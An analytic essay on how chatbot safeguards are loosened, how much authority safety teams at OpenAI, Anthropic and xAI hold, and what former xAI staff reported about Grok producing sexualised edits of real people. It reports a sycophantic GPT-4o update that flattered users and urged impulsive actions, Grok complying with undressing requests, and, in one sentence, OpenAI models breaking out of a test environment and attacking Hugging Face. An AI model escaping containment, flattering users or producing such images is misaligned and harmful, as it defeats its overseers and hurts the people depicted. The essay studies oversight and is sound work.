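# Safety teams' influence over chatbot deployment and outside verification of safeguards

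## How a chatbot's restrictions are set and loosened

Companies restrict the output of public chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and the AI characters in Meta's apps. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful output, including training, written instructions, filters, age limits and account rules. Companies continue to tighten and loosen safeguards after launch. A loosening is a change after which a chatbot in public use produces content it used to refuse or restrict. Disputes about loosening tend to concern how much say the company gave its safety team, the staff whose job is to find and limit harm from a product, and how much of the decision outsiders can reconstruct.

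### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and asks a chatbot to undress her, as X users asked Grok to do with pictures of real people in the winter of 2025–26. Six layers of safeguards affect the outcome.

The model itself may refuse a request. It learns to do so in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes what it answers, what it declines and how. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a bad update, describes this procedure for ChatGPT. Staff take a base model and train it on examples of ideal responses (for the photograph, presumably a refusal). The model then answers many prompts, and each answer is scored on several reward signals: correctness, safety, fit with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. How firmly a model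 refuses therefore depends partly on the weight given to each signal, and it can start refusing less often even though nobody has deleted a rule.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing with them). The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. Changes made through training are slow, because each needs a training run and a round of tests. Even going back to the previous version took about 24 hours.

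Companies define an ideal response in behaviour rules, a written account of how the chatbot should respond. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Meta kept its own, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, confidential until Reuters obtained a copy. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed Reuters's description of the document as more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's AI products. A policy manager can rewrite the paragraph on sexualised images of real people in an afternoon, but users will notice no change until trainers write new examples from it or engineers build it into a prompt or a filter.

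The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation, is much quicker to change because editing it requires no retraining. On the April weekend just described, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage and only began the full rollback on Monday. A few weeks later, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 in the morning and circumvented the code review that should have caught it, according to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. For the photograph, the important part of the prompt is how it handles doubtful cases. HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* reports that Virginia, which is suing over Grok's images, quotes published prompt text that told Grok to "assume good intent".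 An instruction like that would make Grok more likely to comply with a request whenever consent is unclear.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model) describes how they handle an image edit. A language model first compares the request with policy and can refuse it before any image work begins. A second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, then examines the text and the uploaded photograph and can block generation. If an image is generated, the monitor checks it too before the user sees it.

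OpenAI tested this arrangement with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In tests of the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst on sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts, 10.4% ended in a harmless picture, and 0.52% showed the user a forbidden image. Across all categories of harm, the safeguards blocked only 21.9% of attempts, and 77.0% ended harmlessly. Blocking therefore provides nearly all the protection against sexual content, so whoever can relax it controls most of that protection. OpenAI does not split the blocked attempts by stage, so it is unclear how often the image model would have produced a forbidden image without the blocking.

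A feature may also be unavailable to a particular user because companies vary their settings by age, payment and country. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating from ChatGPT accounts whether their owners were under 18. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* reports that accounts the system classifies as belonging to minors automatically get extra protections, and that a misclassified adult can regain full access by submitting a selfie to an identity-checking firm. The same month, X restricted image editing through the @Grok account to paying subscribers.

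Account enforcement comes last, when the company suspends or reports a user after the misuse has happened. In the United States, reports of suspected child exploitation go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and they are among the few records of enforcement outside the company. Oregon, which is also suing, alleges that NCMEC could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of more than 135,000 reports from xAI because the rest lacked basic information such as location, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. X's safety account says that the company takes action against offending accounts and reports relevant activity to the police, which could be true even if Oregon's allegation is correct.

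Companies seldom publish who holds which switch, so the columns below on staff and internal records rest partly on ordinary practice in software firms.

| Layer | Who usually changes it | How fast users feel it | Record inside | Record outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Research and post-training staff | Slowly: a training run, then tests; about a day to roll back | Training data, reward weights, test results, launch approval | Release note or system card, sometimes neither |
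| Behaviour rules | Policy, legal and safety staff | Only once training, prompts or filters follow | Drafts, comments, sign-offs | A published version, or a leak |
| System prompt | Product engineers | Minutes to hours | Code history with name and time | Published prompt, where one exists |
| Input and output filters | Safety engineers | Hours to days | Thresholds, policy text, counts of blocks | Summary figures in a system card |
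| Product settings | Product managers | Hours, often for one country or account type | Switch history, launch decision | Announcement, help page, users' own experience |
| Account enforcement | Trust-and-safety staff | At once, for one user | Case files | Reports to NCMEC or the police |

### Why a loosening is hard to see from outside

A model's name does not show exactly which version is running. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year under that name, and an update often combined many small adjustments to the training. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later conceded that its release notes had told users too little, and promised to announce even subtle updates. OpenAI also tries candidate models on a small number of users before a launch, so those users may not have the same model as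 everyone else. A tester who logs a refusal from "GPT-4o" in March and compliance in May may have compared two different models, or one model under two system prompts.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down on Grok’s Sexual Deepfake Problem* examined X's new limits of January 2026 and found that they depended on how the user accessed Grok. X said that no user, free or paying, could still use the @Grok account to put real people into bikinis. With a free account, Gizmodo's reporter could still generate images through the Grok tab on X, and the standalone Grok site produced a picture of Elon Musk in a bikini and would also remove the bikini. A tester who used only the @Grok account and one who used only the website would therefore have reached opposite conclusions, each accurate for the version tested.

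Outside scrutiny also varies between versions of a chatbot. Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) counts three variants of Grok in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, an opinion article that draws on her own study of the ties between X and Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok in the yearly risk reports it must produce under EU law, and notes that none of the three reports so far did. In Britain, the online regulator Ofcom (2026) said it could investigate X over the images, but the law did not then let it investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act leaves out much of what happens between one user and a chatbot.

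Published records give an incomplete picture of a chatbot's restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is more open than most about its system prompts, but for current models its *System prompts* page covers only one of the versions in use, which runs in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic also sells the same capabilities on two sets of terms. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026 list Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is for organisations that have passed a verification programme. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the 3:15 a.m. incident, but the public copy did not always match the prompt in use. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal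 its system prompt* that this line was missing from the published history.

Filters are the hardest layer to follow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card and the one for version 2.5 describe the monitor in almost the same way, except that the newer card adds that OpenAI has trained it to reason about "prompt intent" as well as policy. OpenAI also says it has improved its safety policies and now evaluates by the real risk of harmful output more than by matching categories. These changes might make the filter stricter or looser, and OpenAI gives neither the thresholds nor the dates they changed. The test figures suggest it became stricter. In the sexual category, forbidden images reached the user in 2.07% of attempts with version 2.0 and 0.52% with Sunburst, but OpenAI cautions that no difference of this kind in its results was statistically significant.

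### When a company has good reason to loosen

Stricter safeguards can make a chatbot safer but less useful, because it also refuses more permitted requests. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o image generator on material from outside testers who had tried to break its safeguards. With filters alone, 95.5% of results stayed within policy. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised that to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests refused rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. A person's request to see a tattoo on her own bare shoulder, for example, resembles an abusive edit in most respects a filter can detect, so stricter safeguards block more requests like hers.

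OpenAI gave reasons of this kind for its planned "adult mode". According to IT Brief Australia, verified adults would get franker discussion of sexuality, relationships and medical topics, partly because creative professionals and other users had complained that the existing limits were too tight for complex writing or research. At the time, OpenAI expected to launch the mode in the first quarter of 2026, provided its age-prediction system worked well enough. The plan loosens restrictions, but its stated reason and precondition give outsiders something to check.

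Self-harm is a more difficult case because strict rules can also do harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after exchanging hundreds of messages with ChatGPT about suicide and distress, say that OpenAI relaxed its rules in the months before his death, so that the chatbot continued such conversations where it had once refused. Jungco (2025), in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, notes that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse prompts that promote, encourage or depict self-harm. OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said that it continuously refines its systems to protect users better. A clinician could reasonably advise against a flat refusal because it shuts out a person in distress. Another could answer, as the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe does in Jungco's article, that AI lacks the nuance to recognise distress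 and respond well. No one can tell from a rule's new wording which advice was right for a given product. It matters more whether the company assessed the risk before changing the rule, who made the decision, and whether outsiders can verify the answers.

### Allegations, statements, documents and findings

Claims about loosening come in four forms, and news coverage often runs them together.

A government's claim remains an allegation until a court or regulator upholds it. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) announces a lawsuit, although its headline reads like a verdict. Oregon and Virginia each sued SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. On 2 December, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI,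 2026) still described the allegations in both cases as unresolved.

A company statement is good evidence of what the company claimed on a given day, but its scope needs careful reading. In January 2026 X said, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, that it now blocked images of real people in underwear and similar attire "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", where such images are illegal. That wording did not cover the standalone Grok site, so Gizmodo's experiment there did not contradict it. X's reply to the state lawsuits, reported in Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, has a similar gap. X said that people who made explicit deepfakes had deliberately broken its terms and that it would keep adjusting its protections, but the states' complaint is largely about which protections the company built before those people used Grok.

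A system prompt, rule book or internal message shows what somebody wrote and often when, but does not on its own show that the product behaved accordingly. For example, anyone can check Virginia's quotation of Grok's prompt against the published text, but the claim that the wording led to the images is still the state's argument.

A finding comes from a body with the legal power to decide, after the company has had a chance to respond. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that if the evidence gives Ofcom reasonable grounds to believe that X broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice with its reasons, and X can respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom established that users who had not proved their age could, under specific conditions, access some pornography behind X's age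 gate. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside that part of the investigation without making a finding on compliance. As of its update of 14 October 2026, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still examining whether it had grounds for a provisional notice about the illegal images.

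## What safety teams are allowed to decide

Whether a safety team can stop its company from loosening a chatbot's safeguards depends first on the powers the company has given it. Large AI developers set out some of those powers in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and who decides on release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff assess the risk and the chief executive makes or shares the final decision. Both companies' frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so they don't cover most disputes over what a chatbot will say or draw.

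### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns reviews to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of senior staff. For each release within the policy's scope, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report, which the group uses to judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also considers a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. OpenAI wants any such demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

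The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who is responsible for "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership does not have to wait for the recommendation, because "the SAG does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, so a member who advises against a launch depends on the same executives for reappointment.

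The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees leadership. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The foundation says the committee's responsibilities cover safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and under the framework "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The framework does not require leadership to get the committee's approval before a launch, so the committee has to learn of a problem and choose to step in.

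The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on some narrower matters. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power could be considerable, because releases outside the framework don't require a report to the group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 has been in force since July, gives a safety official a larger formal role. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's public models and some internal ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, which then goes with their comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of implementing the policy. These two "will make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment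 is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The governance clauses include no procedure for a disagreement between them.

The two officials normally make the decision before sending it to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust must both approve the report in advance if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger competitors already create.

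Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish similar frameworks. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind left the decision on general release to corporate governance bodies, Meta left it to a leadership team, and xAI planned to name a responsible owner for each risk. None of the three gave a safety team an explicit veto.

### Which harms the frameworks cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The list does not include sexual material, self-harm or companionship.

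The first version of the framework also covered persuasion, which brought it closer to everyday conversation. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025 because it said persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would address those risks through its behaviour rules, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also places its research on users' emotional well-being outside the framework.

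A second OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a lower bar. Written to meet Californian and European law, it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It restores a category called harmful manipulation, but its examples are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to this category as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users one at a time would be hard to fit under the framework's definition of risk, however many users it harmed, because each death would be a separate incident. A lawyer might argue for a broader reading because the definition is worded inclusively, but the four risk categories OpenAI lists leave little room for one.

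Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also focused on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's framework also covered loss of control over a model, and Google DeepMind's covered harmful manipulation.

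OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks therefore do not cover a request to undress a woman in a photograph, or a decision to start granting such requests. At OpenAI, the relevant document is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and care, and conceded that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group no part in revising the Model Spec. OpenAI has safeguards against lesser harms, as it notes in the framework, but its published rules about who recommends and who decides apply only to releases within the framework's scope.

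### Whether a change to a released model triggers a review

The Preparedness Framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks of that threshold. OpenAI's examples include adding significant new features, letting customers fine-tune a model, and releasing small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

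The framework's test for review concerns a model's capabilities, but loosening safeguards usually changes its behavior instead. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, probably brought the model no closer to being able to design a weapon. On a plain reading, the framework required no review of that update, and it would require none for a system prompt edit that makes a chatbot more likely to write sexual material.

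Changes that loosen safeguards against catastrophic misuse, however, should go back to the Safety Advisory Group. For example, if OpenAI relaxed the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons on a model it had already classed as highly capable in biology, the Safeguards Report would no longer describe the product accurately.

The Frontier Governance Framework is more explicit about events after release. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI promises to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Such grounds could include further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier integration into OpenAI's products, or a serious incident. The company also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if capabilities have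 not materially changed, so most changes in tone or permitted content would again not require one.

Anthropic relies on reporting changes to its protections after they happen. Each Risk Report must describe noteworthy changes since the previous report, including temporary lapses, and how they affected the level of risk. A reader could therefore learn that Anthropic had weakened a protection against catastrophic misuse, but perhaps only months later.

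A clause in OpenAI's framework might create a record of more ordinary changes. For highly capable models, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve all changes to systems and applications through a formal process before deployment. This security control is meant to protect the models from attackers and rogue insiders. If OpenAI applies it to system prompts and filters, the records should show who loosened a restriction and when, though not whether a safety team agreed.

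### How a team loses its say

The table lists seven ways a safety team can lose influence while keeping its formal powers. The last column describes the records a company would ordinarily have on file, which outsiders may never see.

| How authority is lost | What happens | Written trace |
|---|---|---|
| Being overruled | The team advises against a change and an executive approves it anyway | Good, if both the advice and the decision were in writing |
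| Being bypassed | The change goes out without the team's review, or somebody classes it as exempt | Weak: a gap where the review should be |
| Too few staff | The team has the right to review but lacks the people or time to do it properly | Partial: headcount, test dates, unfinished work |
| No clear person to escalate to | Staff see a problem and do not know who can stop the launch | Weak: unanswered or misdirected messages |
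| Engagement targets | Managers judge the team by how much people use the product, so an effective safeguard can count against it | Good: written targets and performance reviews |
| Reorganisation into product teams | Safety staff start reporting to the people who build or ship the product | Good for the move itself, poor for its effects |
| Rewritten rules | The company removes or weakens the requirement on which the team relied | Good, if the company keeps the old versions |

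Overruling should be the easiest to establish where a framework applies. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If leadership then chose differently, an investigator with access could compare its decision with the group's. For ordinary chatbot content, the only evidence may be a passing remark, like the internal Meta message that attributed a choice to a "Mark decision".

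Bypassing a safety process can look like a decision about whether a model falls under it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. That position is defensible if the model added no dangerous capability, and OpenAI may have reviewed it internally without publishing a report. But whoever decides whether a model counts as frontier also decides how closely outsiders can scrutinize it.

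Shortages of staff or time are harder to judge because there is no agreed standard for how many people or weeks a review needs. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that the description was not very fair. Automated tests can shorten a review without weakening it, so a review's length alone does not show how thorough it was. Team size alone is also inconclusive, including for xAI, whose safety team was small.

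A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Someone in that position would struggle to object to a launch because they would first have to find out which rule it broke.

Anthropic has a more definite procedure for complaints. Staff can report a suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and there is more than one possible recipient. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. The procedure only covers breaches of the policy, so an employee worried about a chatbot's romantic conversations with teenagers would need to raise the concern another way.

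### When the company rewrites the rules

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest example of a rule that a company withdrew. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) summarised the pledge as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate protections were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this meant pausing development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

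Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general commitment. Anthropic now promises a delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. The argument has some force for catastrophic risks, since one company's restraint does not remove the danger from the others. But the new rule makes it harder for staff to stop a release. Under the old rule, they could point to a missing protection and say the company had promised to wait. Now they have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that waiting is worthwhile, while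 competitors may be moving ahead.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This addresses the fear that the new policy might forbid caution, but it does not restore the obligation to pause. Version 3.2 added a check from outside management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval.

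Anthropic publishes earlier versions of the policy and marks many of the changes, so readers can trace even small revisions. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the short deadline led to rushed and poorer tests. That may well be right, but the company also relaxed a limit after missing it. Outsiders can debate the change only because Anthropic disclosed both the missed deadline and the extension.

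OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards, without rewriting the framework, if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework because its models were nearing or reaching the highest danger thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI would involve outside organisations in the revision.

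In the 2025 version, OpenAI said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, the higher of its two thresholds. Two weeks after the company announced the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that its model Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. The company had already put a significant share of its work on Astra on hold, so it had not ignored the threshold. But it was revising the rules for its most dangerous class of model when it already had such a model, which is when commercial pressure on the people writing the rules is greatest.

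### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In May 2024 it disbanded Superalignment, a team working on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and in October it broke up the team that advised on readiness for advanced AI. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost one head to a reassignment in July 2024 and another in spring 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had by then put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread preparedness work across several teams. In 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

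OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company later disbanded its Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and a later Next Web article stated as fact that the team had been dissolved.

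Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks. Constantin was concerned that no single team still had an overview of all the risks, and OpenAI replied, in effect, that one manager did. Whether that is enough depends on things an organisation chart does not show, such as whether Jain can delay a launch and how many people she has to compare risks across subjects.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives arguments for and against moving safety staff closer to the researchers who build the models. A separate team that sees a model only at the end can find problems, but only after colleagues have made many of the important choices. The GPT-4o update supports the argument for moving safety staff closer, because a safety researcher working with the training team could have questioned the reward based on users' ratings before the model learned from it.

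The argument against placing safety researchers in the team that builds the model is that a separate team can act as a counterweight. A researcher who shares a manager and a deadline with the people building the model has more reason to accept a compromise, and a disagreement may end in a conversation that nobody records. A separate team is more likely to put its objections in writing, if only because it has to send them to somebody else.

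I expect the separate team to fail by getting involved too late, and the integrated team by giving in too soon.

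## What staff told reporters about loosened restrictions

Much of what the public knows about how xAI relaxed Grok's limits comes from people who worked there and later talked to reporters. The most detailed account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin that The Washington Post published in February 2026. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Elon Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some interviewees spoke only on condition of anonymity because they feared professional retaliation. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one.

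The investigation's main claim is that xAI, wanting more users, embraced sexual material, rolled back its restrictions on it and ignored warnings from staff. That claim combines many smaller ones, and the support for them is very uneven, since the reporters had a document for some and one person's recollection for others. When Siddiqui and colleagues attribute something to "two of the people", a reader cannot tell whether they are the same two as in the previous paragraph, or whether both saw the event themselves.

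### Spring and summer 2025

In spring 2025, weeks before Musk officially left his government post, xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which helps shape how Grok responds to users. Employees had to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver, and the Post obtained a copy, which makes this earliest event one of the best supported.

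The waiver alone does not show that xAI was loosening its restrictions. A company that wanted Grok to refuse more sexual requests might need the same form, since someone has to look at unacceptable material to label it. Some employees suspected that xAI was now willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users. The best evidence for their suspicion comes from a manager, who said that in the following months the team had to listen to a stream of sexual audio while training Grok to take part in such conversations. The audio included lewd conversations between Tesla occupants and the car's chatbot. This is one person's account, though a manager would probably know what the work was for.

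Musk was constantly at xAI's offices after he left government in May, and sometimes slept there, according to two people. Two people also said that he repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent conversing with Grok. This gave staff a reason to see safeguards as a drawback, because a refusal that ends a conversation lowers the metric while an hour-long flirtatious exchange raises it. Neither source is reported as saying that xAI judged its safety staff by the metric. The metric also doesn't easily explain the waiver, which came before Musk's full-time return, although he had been a visible presence at the company since early spring.

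Around the same time, xAI changed its rules for labelling, the work of marking up Grok's outputs for use in post-training. Three people said the company had originally advised several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. An employee who worked on Grok's audio recognition said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

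Another person, who worked with the image generator, was told that labelling AI-made nude images of people was fine. This account is more ambiguous than the audio worker's, because the labelled images could be used to train either a model to make such pictures or a filter to detect them.

The same person told reporters they had often encountered requests for Grok to "undress" someone since spring 2025, and estimated that it complied about 90 percent of the time. This estimate is one worker's impression of the requests that reached them, not a refusal rate, which is the share of a fixed set of disallowed requests that a chatbot declines. Nobody outside xAI knows how the company selected the requests this worker saw. The person may also have counted both bikini images and full nudity as compliance.

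If this rough estimate is anywhere near right, Grok was already fulfilling most of these requests more than half a year before the scandal. The timing, though not the percentage, is supported by a June 2025 post on X about how Grok would undress or edit photographs of real women, which drew more than 27 million views.

Earlier interviews make the account of sexual training material more credible. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) relays a September 2025 Business Insider report based on interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI employees. Twelve, including some who still worked there, said they were exposed to large amounts of explicit material during training, including users' requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They spoke three months before the wave of undressing images, so that scandal cannot have influenced their memories.

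Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion with a sexual manner. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained Ani's instructions. One line reads "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and others tell Ani to be extremely jealous and sexually forward. Another companion's instructions include "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story". These written instructions show that xAI wanted its companions to hold users' attention, which fits what the two sources said about Musk's metric. But Ani was a new product built to be suggestive, so its prompt does not show that xAI had removed a limit from the ordinary chatbot.

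### Warnings at X

X and xAI had the same owner but separate safety staff. Two of the Post's sources said safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. The Post does not claim to have seen the messages. If they survive, they would show when the warnings began and who received them.

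Two other news organisations had reported similar warnings. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* (CNN, January 2026), Gold cites a source with knowledge of X who said that staff consistently raised concerns about Grok's content, both internally and to Musk himself. Gold also cites a November 2025 report by The Information, which said that X staff feared Grok's image generator could spread illegal or harmful images, and that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. The Information's report is the most useful of the three because its date shows that the press covered the concern before it covered the images.

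One of the Post's sources explained why X was badly prepared. Platforms usually find child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal pictures. An image that Grok has just edited isn't in the database, so it triggers no automatic warning. Because X had long allowed pornography, its filters also had to distinguish pictures of consenting adults from altered photographs of strangers.

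Two people said X's safety teams had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Gold's sources at both companies also said X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly. "Ignored" may therefore not describe what happened to every warning. Some may have reached a manager who dismissed them, and others may never have reached anyone responsible for Grok.

According to two people, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. News reports often repeat this figure without explaining that the team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour were responsible for preventing other widespread harms. The team's size is therefore good evidence that xAI put few resources into catastrophic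 risks, but weaker evidence about who, if anyone, reviewed image edits.

### December 2025

Three of those senior leaders announced on X in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led the safety team for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led post-training for personality and model behaviour. Because all three announced it themselves, the reports of their departures don't depend on an anonymous source. Neither the Post nor CNN reports their reasons.

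Around the same time, Musk held a meeting with staff from several xAI teams at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, Grok's image and video generator, according to a single source. The source also told Gold that Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok for a long time. Gold places the meeting and the resignations next to each other, but no one she quotes says that one led to the other.

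In December, xAI also built its editing tools into X and let anyone with an account make AI pictures. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that this let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. Late that month, users discovered they could tag Grok under someone else's photograph and ask for an edit. Grok then produced sexualised images, millions of them by one research group's estimate.

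If the labeller's estimate is about right, the December release need not have loosened Grok's restrictions on undressing people by much. xAI changed who could make these requests and made the results public by default. A safety team that reviewed only the model's refusals would have found little new, and might have missed a great deal that had changed in the product.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that xAI could have added a check for children in images, though it would have slowed responses, used more computing and made Grok refuse some harmless requests. On 1 January an xAI employee replied to a complaint on X that the team was looking into tightening the guardrails further. The reply is one of the few statements in these articles from someone working on Grok at the time.

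### Musk's public answers

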